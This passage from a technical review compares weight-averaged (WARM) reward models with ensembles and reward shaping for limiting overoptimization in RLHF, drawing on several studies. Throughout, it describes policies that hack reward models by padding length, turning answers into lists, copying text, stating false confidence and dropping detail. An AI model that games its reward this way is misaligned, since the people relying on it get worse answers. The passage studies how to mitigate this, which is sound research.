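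- **Merged, M = 6.** The peak was higher again, and the control reward stayed high for longer.
- **Merged, M = 10.** The collapse came later still, but the peak was no higher than with M = 6.

Ramé and colleagues suspect that M = 10 did not raise the peak because the last four models were less accurate than the first six. The error formula for weight averaging also predicts little benefit from going beyond six models. Neither explanation accounts for why the collapse came later. The extra models may have further weakened features that only a few runs had learned and that the policy might otherwise have exploited late in training, but nobody has tested this.

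A later collapse is useful even without a higher peak. Developers usually have no control model for detecting when quality starts to fall, so they may stop training too late. If quality stays near its peak for thousands of steps, a poor guess about when to stop does less harm.

### The 99.8% and 79.4% win rates

After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with the M = 6 model won 99.8% of comparisons with the starting policy, according to PaLM-L. This was the highest win rate of any policy. But a policy trained with a single reward model won 98.5%, according to the slides, so almost all of the advantage over the starting policy came from reinforcement learning rather than merging. Merging reduced the share of losses from 1.5% to 0.2%.

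In the more informative direct comparison, the same M = 6 policy won 79.4% of the time against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 1.35, roughly four times the largest gain in the clean best-of-N tests. The policies and judges differ between the two tests, but the results suggest that merging matters more when a policy is trained with the reward model than when the reward model only picks from a list of responses.

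The M = 6 policy had its highest control reward at step 3,500. No other policy, at any of the steps tested between 2,000 and 6,000, beat it. The 79.4% win rate therefore mainly reflects a better policy near its peak. It does not measure how much merging reduced the later collapse, and the paper gives no single number for that.

The result depends heavily on which steps are compared. Ramé and colleagues also compared the M = 6 policy with the single-model policy at equal numbers of steps, for three values of β. The M = 6 policy won between about 20% and 80% of the time, so the single-model policy was clearly ahead at some steps and settings.

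A possible reason is that policies learn more slowly from a merged model. In WARM's simplified theory, merging shrinks all the scores, which has the same effect as a larger β. The policy then drifts less, so any collapse comes later, even if the merged model is no better at ranking summaries. The paper does not compare the scales of the merged and unmerged models' scores, so the size of this effect is unknown.

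Slower learning cannot explain the whole improvement. When Ramé and colleagues plotted control reward against KL divergence instead of training steps, merged models still gave more control reward at the same KL divergence. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. If the same holds here, rescaling the scores could make the collapse happen after more training steps, but it could not increase the control reward at a given KL divergence.

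### Changing the KL coefficient

Ramé and colleagues repeated the clean-label runs with a stronger and a weaker KL penalty. Each row of the table covers all the reward models they tested with one KL coefficient.

| β | Training steps | Highest KL | Lowest and highest control reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17,500 | about 700 | 2 and 10 |
| 0.003 | 8,000 | about 1,000 | 3 and 11 |
| 0.001 | 8,000 | about 2,000 | −7.5 and 10 |

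With the weakest penalty, at least one policy ended far below the starting policy. The penalty was too small to prevent this, because a KL of 2,000 subtracts only 2 points from the reward when β is 0.001. The strongest penalty slowed the drift, so the runs took more than twice as many steps, but the control reward still fell to about 2 in the worst case. A KL penalty strong enough to slow the collapse may also hold the policy back before it has improved much.

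The best β was lower for the merged model than for a single one. Ramé and colleagues conclude that merging lets a policy move farther from its starting point before quality falls. Their conclusion fits the higher control reward at equal KL, but the best β would also be lower if the merged model gave smaller scores. A developer who replaces a single reward model with a merged one should therefore retune β, because the old value could hide part of the benefit.

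### Reinforcement learning with swapped labels

When 25% of the training labels were swapped, Ramé and colleagues used β = 0.01 and tested merges of two and six reward models (M = 2 and M = 6). Merging again gave more control reward at the same KL than the ensemble or the single models, and merging six models worked better than merging two.

But merging did not make up for the wrong labels. The highest control reward of any policy trained with swapped labels was about 7, compared with about 10 for clean labels at the same β. Part of this difference may come from shorter training (10,000 steps instead of 17,500) and from β acting as a stronger penalty, since random swaps shrink the score differences a reward model learns. The policies trained with swapped labels reached a KL of only about 175, compared with about 700 for clean labels, so they had less opportunity to improve or collapse.

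### Would people agree with the judge?

PaLM-L also labelled the reward models' training data, so its biases may have inflated the win rates. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used human judges in a similar experiment, reported in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained a PaLM 2 policy on the same summarization task, with a single reward model that had learned from PaLM 2 L's labels. Ramé and colleagues took their labelling method and their version of REINFORCE from this work. People preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting policy's 71% of the time. In the WARM experiments, the single-model policy's win rate was 98.5% with PaLM-L as the judge. The two policies differ, and Lee and colleagues used a larger reward model, but the 27-point gap suggests that PaLM-L's win rates are much higher than people's would be.

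A rough conversion is possible. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, counting only pairs where the human labeller was confident. Suppose people agree with the judge's verdict 78% of the time, whichever policy it favours. The share of comparisons that the merged model's policy would win among people is then

0.794 × 0.78 + 0.206 × 0.22 ≈ 0.66.

The same calculation turns 98.5% into 77%, which is still above the 71% that people gave the similar policy. The true figure for merging may therefore be below 66%. It would probably still be above 50%, but a two-to-one advantage is much less impressive than four-to-one.

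The control reward is less independent than it may seem. In an online reply to a reader, Ramé and colleagues said the control model was trained on the same dataset as the reward models under test. It is also a PaLM model, though pretrained differently, and it probably learned PaLM-L's preferences from the same labels. If PaLM-L favours a certain style too much, both measures could rise as the policy adopts that style.

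Lee and colleagues found that their trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting policy. The extra length may have influenced even the human judges, although the trained policies were still preferred after a correction for length. The WARM paper does not report the length of its policies' summaries.

### An ensemble of only two

The ensemble in these experiments never had more than two members, because running several reward models throughout training required too many computing resources. The better results of the merged models with M = 6 and M = 10 therefore don't show that merging beats an ensemble, since those models also had more members, and an ensemble of six would also benefit from the extra members.

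Only the comparison at M = 2 separates the two, since the merged model and the ensemble had the same members. The merged model led to a clearly better policy, which is surprising because its accuracy on clean labels differed from the ensemble's by only a fraction of a percentage point. Small differences in accuracy can matter during reinforcement learning because training pushes the policy toward summaries that the reward model scores wrongly, and those may be rare in a fixed test set. Ramé and colleagues offer smoother rewards as another explanation.

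Chance could also have contributed, because a policy can find an exploitable error sooner in one run than in another, and the paper reports no repeated reinforcement-learning runs for the same reward model. The evidence for merging over ensembling in reinforcement learning comes from one pair of reward models for each kind of label, on one task, summarizing Reddit posts.

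## Do independent tests agree, and does merging beat an ensemble?

Independent tests have not confirmed that a merged reward model beats an ensemble. In one test the two performed about equally, and in another the ensemble mostly did better. Merging did better against single reward models, though not in every test.

### What ensembles can do

The best comparison is the 2023 experiment by Coste and colleagues, who optimized policies against ensembles of five reward models. The five differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting values of the scoring head. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training pairs and supplied the gold score.

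They combined the five scores r₁, …, r₅ in three ways:

mean = (r₁ + … + r₅) / 5

worst case = the lowest of r₁, …, r₅

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ · (variance of the five scores)

Suppose four models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7 by mistake, while a second answer gets 2.6 points from all five. With λ = 0.5, the combined scores are:

| Method | First answer | Second answer |
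|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Worst case | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 1.0 | 2.6 |

One faulty model is enough to give the wrong answer the higher mean score, while the two cautious methods avoid this mistake. A merged model approximates the mean and has no equivalent of these methods, because it outputs only one score, leaving no disagreement to penalize.

Coste and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three kinds of ensemble (mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted) raised the final gold score over the average single model, by roughly 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% when 25% of the labels were wrong. Of the three, only the mean ensemble still overoptimized with the wrong labels.

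Overoptimization was harder to stop in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious ensembles reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss in gold score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which also limited the policy's improvement.

The table shows how often the ensembles' answers beat those of single reward models, according to the gold model, when 25% of the labels were wrong.

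| Reward model size | Ensemble | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Mean | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| 7 million | Uncertainty-weighted | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Mean | 72.3% | 56.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Uncertainty-weighted | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The mean ensemble was much less useful in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N. Its 50.8% win rate is indistinguishable from no improvement, since that rate varied by about 3.5 points depending on which single model it was compared with. This is probably because a policy can learn to write answers that only some members overrate. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the mean score, the variance among the members' scores rose to 2.5 to 3 times its initial value. With the uncertainty penalty and noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%.

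The original WARM experiments compared merging with a mean ensemble of two reward models in reinforcement learning, where the mean ensemble is weakest. Two members are also too few, since Coste and colleagues found that going from three members to four helped noticeably, while adding a fifth usually helped little more.

They also found that a reward model's loss on held-out pairs did not predict whether it would resist overoptimization. In best-of-N, the model with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Any comparison with a single reward model therefore depends partly on which one the researchers use. Coste and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the results of all five single models.

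### Four rounds of new preferences

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides the most direct independent comparison of merging and ensembling. In iterated RLHF, developers collect preferences on the current policy's answers, train a new reward model on those preferences, train the policy again, and repeat. After several rounds they have several reward models and must decide how to use them.

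Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. The gold model was the 7-billion-parameter network that Coste and colleagues had used. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL coefficient of 0.0001. When they compared reward models, they restarted the policy from its original weights each time.

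By the fourth round, the choices were to use only the latest reward model, average the scores of all four, average their weights, or train one model on the preferences from all four rounds. The first three gave about the same gold score, differing noticeably only at medium KL values. Training one model on all the preferences worked better, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. Most of these results use eight random seeds, but the baseline with only the latest data and reward model uses four.

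All the methods did much better in the fourth round than in the first, when the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL of about 200. But the latest model alone improved about as much as the merged model and the ensemble, so the improvement seems to have come from fresh preferences on the policy's own answers rather than from combining reward models.

This does not test WARM as Ramé and colleagues proposed it, because each member was trained on different data. In the fourth round, three of the four members had not been trained on answers from the most recent policy. The first-round policy had already exploited the weaknesses of the first reward model, yet that model still made up a quarter of the average.

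Each member also had only 1,000 pairs to learn from, and averaging the members cannot add anything that none of them had enough data to learn. The reward models of Gao and colleagues needed roughly 2,000 pairs to do better than chance. The 4,000 pooled pairs are above that threshold, although it may be different for these models.

### Did the members share a scoring head?

WARM starts every reward model with the same head. Wolf and colleagues started each reward model from the same checkpoint with a randomly initialized head, but they do not report whether they used the same random values in every round.

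A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each head stays close to its random start, and training teaches the layers below to express the quality of an answer along the direction of that head. Write vᵢ for the head of member i, with length 1, and aᵢ for the quality it assigns to an answer. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so one member's head barely responds to another member's quality signal. The learned part of the score is then

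ensemble: (a₁ + … + a_M) / M

merged model with different heads: (a₁ + … + a_M) / M²

merged model with a shared head: (a₁ + … + a_M) / M.

When the members have different heads, averaging the features shrinks each member's quality signal to 1/M, and the merged head responds to that signal with 1/M of the original strength. A merge of four members keeps a quarter of the ensemble's learned signal. The meaningless part of the score, which comes from applying random heads to the original features, does not shrink compared with the ensemble. The merged model would therefore rank answers less accurately, as well as giving smaller scores.

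The merged models in this experiment did about as well as the ensembles, so either the heads were shared or the calculation exaggerates the problem. But a researcher who merges reward models with different random heads may be testing a weaker method than WARM. Coste and colleagues did use different heads in their ensembles, which is harmless when only the scores are averaged.

The tie may also depend on model size. When Wolf and colleagues used reward models of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, the mean and worst-case ensembles improved the most. By the fourth round, these ensembles came close to the result from pooled preferences.

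### WARM against reward shaping

Merging did much better in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Reward shaping transforms a reward model's score before the policy is trained on it. Fu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. For WARM, they merged five reward models trained with different random seeds and learning rates from 3e-6 to 7e-6.

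Two of the shaping methods matter most here. Min-max scaling maps the scores to a range from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest scores seen so far:

shaped reward = (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the answer with reference answers from the policy before reinforcement learning:

shaped reward = average of σ(r − r_ref) over the reference answers.

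By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability the reward model assigns to the new answer being better than a reference answer. It cannot exceed 1, so the policy gains less and less from raising the score.

The table gives results after one pass through the prompts, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rate is against the policy before reinforcement learning, measured on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test instructions and corrected for answer length. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

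| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 50.00% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Single model, untreated | 0.10% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| WARM | 60.67% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Single model, min-max scaling | 66.98% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Single model, PAR | 70.81% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

WARM prevented a complete collapse. Four other remedies, including reward clipping and a method designed to remove length bias, did not, and ended with win rates of 0.03% or less.

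The 60-point gap between WARM and the single model exaggerates how much better the merged model scores answers. The KL coefficient was only 0.005, and the comparison used the policies at the end of the run, long after the single-model policy had begun to deteriorate. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient for a single model from 0.01 to 0.1, which improved the win rate. A larger KL penalty or earlier stopping would have made the single model a much stronger baseline.

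One reward model with min-max scaling did better than five merged ones, which raises a further question about why WARM helped. At any given moment, the scaling leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but it changes the size of the score differences relative to the KL penalty. If a reward model's scores range over 10 points, min-max scaling divides the differences by 10, so a KL coefficient of 0.005 has the effect of 0.05.

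Some of WARM's benefit could therefore come from the smaller scores that merging may produce. Fu and colleagues did not compare the scales or apply min-max scaling to the merged model, so the size of this effect is unknown. Rescaling is not always enough, since subtracting the running mean and dividing by the running standard deviation, which puts no upper limit on the reward, gave a win rate of 0.03%.

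When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass through the prompts, the win rates of WARM and min-max scaling declined, while PAR's stayed high. As in the original experiments, merging delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. PAR works on the output of any reward model, so developers could also apply it to a merged one.

The experiment did not include an ensemble, so it supports merging over an untreated single model but does not show whether merging weights works better than averaging scores.

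### An indirect ranking on four larger models

Miao and colleagues did include both, as baselines for their own method, InfoRM. InfoRM passes the reward model's features through a small, noisy layer and penalizes information that does not help predict the preference. This is meant to discard irrelevant features, such as length, before they affect the score.

They trained policies from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 compared the InfoRM policy's answers with those of policies trained with other reward models on four test sets: Anthropic-Helpful, Anthropic-Harmless, AlpacaFarm and PKU-SafeRLHF.

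The table gives InfoRM's margin over each opponent, which is its win percentage minus its loss percentage, averaged over the four test sets. A smaller margin indicates a stronger opponent.

| Language model | Single reward model | WARM | Mean ensemble | Worst-case ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.5 | 43.6 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.1 | 41.9 | 32.1 | 28.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 42.4 | 20.6 | 36.8 |
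| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 | 42.3 | 21.7 | 31.3 |

Against InfoRM, WARM usually did better than a single reward model but worse than the ensembles. In all 16 combinations of language model and test set, InfoRM's margin over WARM was larger than its margin over the mean, worst-case or uncertainty-weighted ensemble. In three of the 16, WARM also did worse than the single reward model.

With a tie counted as half a win, InfoRM won 71% of comparisons with WARM and 64% with the mean ensemble. If those results reflect a single scale of quality, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate that the mean ensemble's policy would beat WARM's about 58% of the time. But Miao and colleagues did not report a direct comparison between the two, and quality may not follow a single scale. For example, a policy that refuses too often could lose badly to InfoRM on some prompts and still do about as well as an ensemble's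 policy with a different weakness.

The ranking also depended on the experiment. In another test, Miao and colleagues used two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt because harmlessness prompts cause more reward hacking. For that test, they used whichever of the three ensembles did best.

| InfoRM's margin over | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 15.6 | 37.1 |
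| Best ensemble | 19.3 | 33.4 |

WARM was the stronger opponent on helpfulness and the ensemble was the stronger one on harmlessness, but their average margins are identical. One interpretation is that merging matches an ensemble when the pressure to exploit the reward is mild but does worse when that pressure is stronger. The prompt mix may not fully explain the margins, since differences in tuning could also change them.

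The KL penalty probably matters more than merging or ensembling on some prompts. The main tables list a single reward model with a KL penalty as a separate method, which suggests that the WARM and ensemble policies were trained without one. On Anthropic-Harmless, InfoRM was nearly even with the single model with a penalty, with margins from −8.1 to 6.5, but it beat WARM by 41 to 46.

On Anthropic-Helpful, by contrast, WARM did better than the single model with a penalty for all four language models. Comparing merging and ensembling without a KL penalty gives little evidence of how they would perform with one. Ramé and colleagues always used a penalty with WARM, and the best ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested needed one to prevent overoptimization.

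### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in nearly everything that could affect the answer:

| Experiment | Models merged | Ensemble | Training of the members | KL coefficient | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramé and colleagues | 2, 6 or 10 | Mean of 2 | Same pairs, shared probed head | 0.001 to 0.01 | PaLM-L and a control model |
| Wolf and colleagues | Up to 4 | Mean or worst case of up to 4 | Different pairs in each round | 0.0001 | 7-billion-parameter gold model |
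| Fu and colleagues | 5 | None | Different seeds and similar learning rates | 0.005 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Miao and colleagues | Several | Mean, worst case and uncertainty-weighted | Independent runs | Probably none | GPT-4 |

Three of the four papers introduced their own method, and in each, that method performed best. Researchers know their own method well and have more reason to tune it than its rivals. Wolf and colleagues, who had no new reward model to promote, found a tie.

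Such a bias could explain why WARM loses to PAR or InfoRM, but not why it ranks below the ensembles in the InfoRM experiments, where both were baselines. A more plausible reason is that merging is easier to get wrong than averaging scores. It requires models with compatible weights, and a poorly merged model can still give scores that look reasonable.

No independent test closely follows the original recipe. Fu and colleagues do not mention probing the head or starting from different stages of instruction tuning. Their highest learning rate was 2.3 times the lowest, versus 10 times for Ramé and colleagues, so their reward models probably differed less from one another. They also removed noisy pairs from the data and trained each model for one pass. The original experiments used roughly eleven passes, which probably left more memorized errors for merging to correct.

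The tests also differ in their judges. When a gold model supplied the training labels, its scores measure how closely a reward model matches that gold model. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 did not supply the labels, so they also penalize faults that the reward model learned from its data. Merging and ensembling could rank differently on these two measures, especially if one method removes more random errors and the other better prevents the policy from exploiting a shared bias.

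### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test would train one set of reward models with a shared, probed head, then compare merging those models with using them as an ensemble. The set would need at least four models, since ensembles of two or three are weaker. The test would also try the ensemble with a worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score as well as the mean.

The researchers would tune the KL coefficient separately for each method and compare gold scores at equal KL divergence. They would also test a single reward model, rescaled to have the same spread of scores as the merged one, to see how much of the gain comes from smaller rewards. If the member models learn from different data, the comparison also needs a baseline model trained on all the available preferences.

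The researchers would need to repeat the whole procedure with new reward models, rather than rerun only the reinforcement learning with the same ones. If win rates vary between repetitions by about 3.5 points, as they did between single models in the ensemble experiments, detecting a true win rate of 55% would take about six repetitions. Matching the number of members is also not the only fair comparison, because an ensemble of four takes more compute to run than one merged model.

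Such a test would be feasible at the scale of the Pythia experiments. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor for four rounds of training, plus 18 hours for scoring by the gold model, or roughly 13 hours per round. Six repetitions of five methods would take about 400 processor hours at that rate, plus the time to train more reward models and run the ensembles.

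## Which errors survive the averaging?

Averaging reward models reduces the errors on which the models differ but keeps the errors they share. Ramé and colleagues give the example that if every model relies mainly on a summary's length, the merged model probably will too. In their simplified theory, a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight however many runs are averaged.

Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the reward models share. Suppose two summaries are equally good, but every reward model gives the longer one 0.5 extra points. The mean score also favours it by 0.5 points, whether M is 2 or 200. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer summary over the shorter one by about 150, relative to the initial policy. An ensemble that penalizes disagreement doesn't help, because its members agree on the extra 0.5 points.

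WARM's members share the pretrained network, the instruction-tuning run, the initial scoring head, and the preference pairs and their labels. Any of these can give every member the same error. Prediction ensembles usually share their preference data too, but only merging requires shared pretraining.

### Same pretraining or different pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much shared pretraining matters. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes. Versions of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every version into five reward models, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks included summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant.

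The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out preference pairs. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their choices varied much more. When two of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 26% of the time if they did not.

Models with the same pretraining also tend to overrate the same summaries. The 3-billion-parameter models gave an average summary a score of 0.67. When one of these models picked a summary from 64, it scored its choice 2.88, while models with the same pretraining gave it 2.63 and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. The model therefore overrated its choice by 0.53 points compared with models with different pretraining, but by only 0.25 points compared with models with the same pretraining. At the two smaller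 sizes, comparison with models with the same pretraining showed less than a third of the overrating.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models, either from one pretrained network or from all five. The original policy generated 64 summaries per post or 32 assistant answers per prompt. The table shows how often the response with the highest mean score beat a response from the original policy.

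| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Five models, same pretraining | Five models, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

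On summaries, the ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining achieved only about 40% of the gain possible with different pretraining. On assistant answers, they achieved 50% to 70%.

The judge in these comparisons was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test at the largest size with PaLM 2 as the judge, which had not seen that data. Ensembles of models with different pretraining were again significantly better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on assistant answers. Single models did worse than either kind of ensemble on both tasks.

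The results for reinforcement learning were less uniform. With the weakest KL penalty and reward models of 770 million parameters, summarization policies scored 1.43 when trained with a single model, 1.56 with the mean of five models with the same pretraining, and 2.04 with the mean of five models with different pretraining. At 3 billion parameters, the scores were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so different pretraining added almost nothing. These scores don't account for how far each policy had moved, and when Eisenstein and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence, different pretraining gave the better trade-off.

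### What merging gives up

A standard breakdown of the error shows what it costs to merge only models with the same pretraining. Suppose an ensemble averages the scores of M reward models from each of K pretrained networks, and all the differences are independent. Its expected squared error is

error = b² + τ²/K + σ²/(KM).

Here b is the error common to all pretrained networks, τ² is the variance between pretrained networks, and σ² is the variance between fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained network. A merged model has K = 1, so if its scores are close to the mean score, adding members reduces only the last term.

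If b² = 0.2, τ² = 0.4 and σ² = 0.4, a single model has an error of 1. Averaging five models with the same pretraining reduces it to 0.68, and averaging an unlimited number of them reduces it to 0.6. Averaging five models with different pretraining reduces it to 0.36.

WARM may do somewhat better than the T5 experiments suggest. Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the random seed in fine-tuning, whereas WARM's runs also differ in their settings and starting checkpoints. But all these differences arise after pretraining, so they do not help with errors that come from the pretrained network.

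Such errors can involve values as well as style. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reward models inherited values from their pretrained networks. Reward models from different families scored similarly on benchmarks but had systematically different values.

A developer with several pretrained networks could combine the two methods by merging the reward models from each network and then averaging the merged models' scores. Neither Ramé and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues tested this combination.

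### Errors that different pretraining does not remove

Even ensembles with different pretraining kept some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against such ensembles, using the mean score, and looked for changes in the policies' answers that went far beyond the preference data:

- **Lists.** About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data.
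- **Length.** Reddit summaries became twice as long, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- **Copying.** The longest passage that a summary shared with the original post also doubled in length.
- **Missing detail.** On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. A short, vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

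Lists were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones, so a developer who checked the data for a preference for lists would have found little sign of one. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully on answers close to the boundary between good and bad, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on answers far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy towards such answers.

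An error can survive even if only some members share it. The share of lists rose to about half with the ensemble and with three of its five members. If only those three rewarded lists, the mean score would keep 60% of the effect. Merging might reduce such partly shared errors more. In WARM's simplified theory, a feature that three of five members use keeps a weight of 0.36 in the merged model, compared with 0.6 in the ensemble. However, developers could not have merged these five members because they were pretrained differently.

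### What more models can achieve

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about how an ensemble improves as it grows. The theorem assumes that scores are bounded, that each reward model is an independent draw from all possible training runs, and that the policy exactly maximizes the ensemble's mean score minus a KL penalty. Here r* is the true reward and r̄ is the mean score over all possible runs.

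As M grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy optimized for r̄, and the expected gap shrinks as 1/√M. If the reward models are unbiased, r̄ equals r*, so the policy's true reward approaches the best possible with that penalty. If they share a bias, adding models only brings the policy closer to the one that is optimal for the biased r̄.

The proof has two steps. The first compares policies optimized for any two rewards r and s:

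difference in true reward ≤ C · (standard deviation of r*) · (distance between r and s).

The distance is the root-mean-square difference between the two scores on answers from the starting policy. The second step is the usual rule for averaging independent errors. If a single model is typically a distance σ from r̄, the mean of M models is typically σ/√M from it, so quadrupling M halves the bound. The paper gives the proof only for unbiased models, but the same two steps work for biased ones with r̄ in place of r*.

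The theorem gives little guidance for ensembles of realistic size, because C can be as large as e^(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute score. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion. If the true reward also lies between −1 and 1, two policies can never differ by more than 2 points in true reward, so the bound is uninformative in practice for five or ten models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments with ensembles.

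Unbiasedness is also a strong assumption. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of labellers who compare refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers. The labels then contain no information about whether a refusal is better than a helpful answer. A reward model can fit them perfectly and still favour either kind of response by any amount. If shared pretraining biases every run towards the same kind, averaging does not remove the bias.

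### From averaged scores to averaged weights

The theorem covers averaging the models' scores, not their weights. Its first step holds for any bounded reward, including a merged model's, but its second step does not apply to a merged model because the merged score is not the mean of the members' scores.

Part of the result could still hold. If the members' weights are independent draws, their average approaches the mean weights of all possible runs at a rate of 1/√M. If small changes in the weights also cause at most proportional changes in the score, the merged score approaches the score of the network with those mean weights at the same rate. But that score can differ from r̄.

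If half of all runs of the two-layer network with score b · v end with both weights at 1.2 and half with both at 0.8, the ensemble's score approaches 1.04 as members are added, while the merged model's score approaches 1. If the true reward is 1.04, the runs are unbiased, but the merged score still settles 0.04 too low.

Extending the theorem to merging would therefore require a limit on how far the merged score can be from the mean score on the starting policy's answers. Developers can estimate this difference by scoring the same answers both ways.

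Another route would be to prove that the network with the mean weights is closer to r* than r̄ is. WARM's simplified theory suggests this could be true if the features that few runs learn are mostly errors.

### Correcting a shared bias directly

Errors in the preference data reach every member of a WARM merge, because all the members train on the same pairs. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that WARM did not stop a policy from learning a bias in the preference data.

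Remedies for shared bias include adding a separate output head that absorbs the effect of length, adding training pairs in which irrelevant features no longer predict the label, and removing the direction in a network's activations that encodes a bias. Ramé and colleagues suggest retraining the last layer or using training methods that favour features that stay reliable across datasets.

Correcting one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues' main experiment is relevant to combining merging with a length correction, although they did not test merged reward models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a single reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token of the answer. They compared two penalty strengths against a baseline without the penalty, using four random seeds for each setting.

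| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the problem.

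If all the members of a merged model reward both length and confident wording, the merged model could still reward confident wording after a length penalty, which corrects only for length. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell whether a correction has removed a bias or replaced it with another. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short reinforcement-learning run with at least two different starting policies. Developers should then measure changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as well as the correctness of the answers.

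## What does merging cost compared with an ensemble?

A merged reward model takes less compute to use than a prediction ensemble, but no less to train. Both methods start with M fine-tuning runs. The ensemble then runs all M models on every answer, while the merged model is a single network, so the compute saved grows with the number of answers to score.

### Six models of 7 billion weights

An ensemble of six reward models with 7 billion weights each, at 2 bytes per weight, occupies 84 GB, while the merged model occupies 14 GB. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the merged model performs about 14 billion operations per token and the ensemble about 84 billion. Training takes about three times as many operations as scoring, or 42 billion per token for each model.

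Suppose each model trains once on 100,000 preference pairs, and a reinforcement-learning run then has 5,000 steps with 128 answers each. If each prompt and its answer total 500 tokens, the run produces 320 million tokens to score. The table shows the processor hours needed at 125 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an Nvidia A100's peak speed.

| Cost in processor hours | Single model | Merged from six | Ensemble of six |
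|---|---|---|---|
| Training the reward models | 9 | 56 | 56 |
| Scoring one reinforcement-learning run | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Total with one run | 19 | 66 | 116 |
| Total with five runs | 59 | 106 | 355 |

For one run, merging costs a little over half as much as the ensemble but more than three times as much as a single model. A developer who has to tune the KL coefficient might realistically need five runs, and over five runs merging costs less than a third as much as the ensemble.

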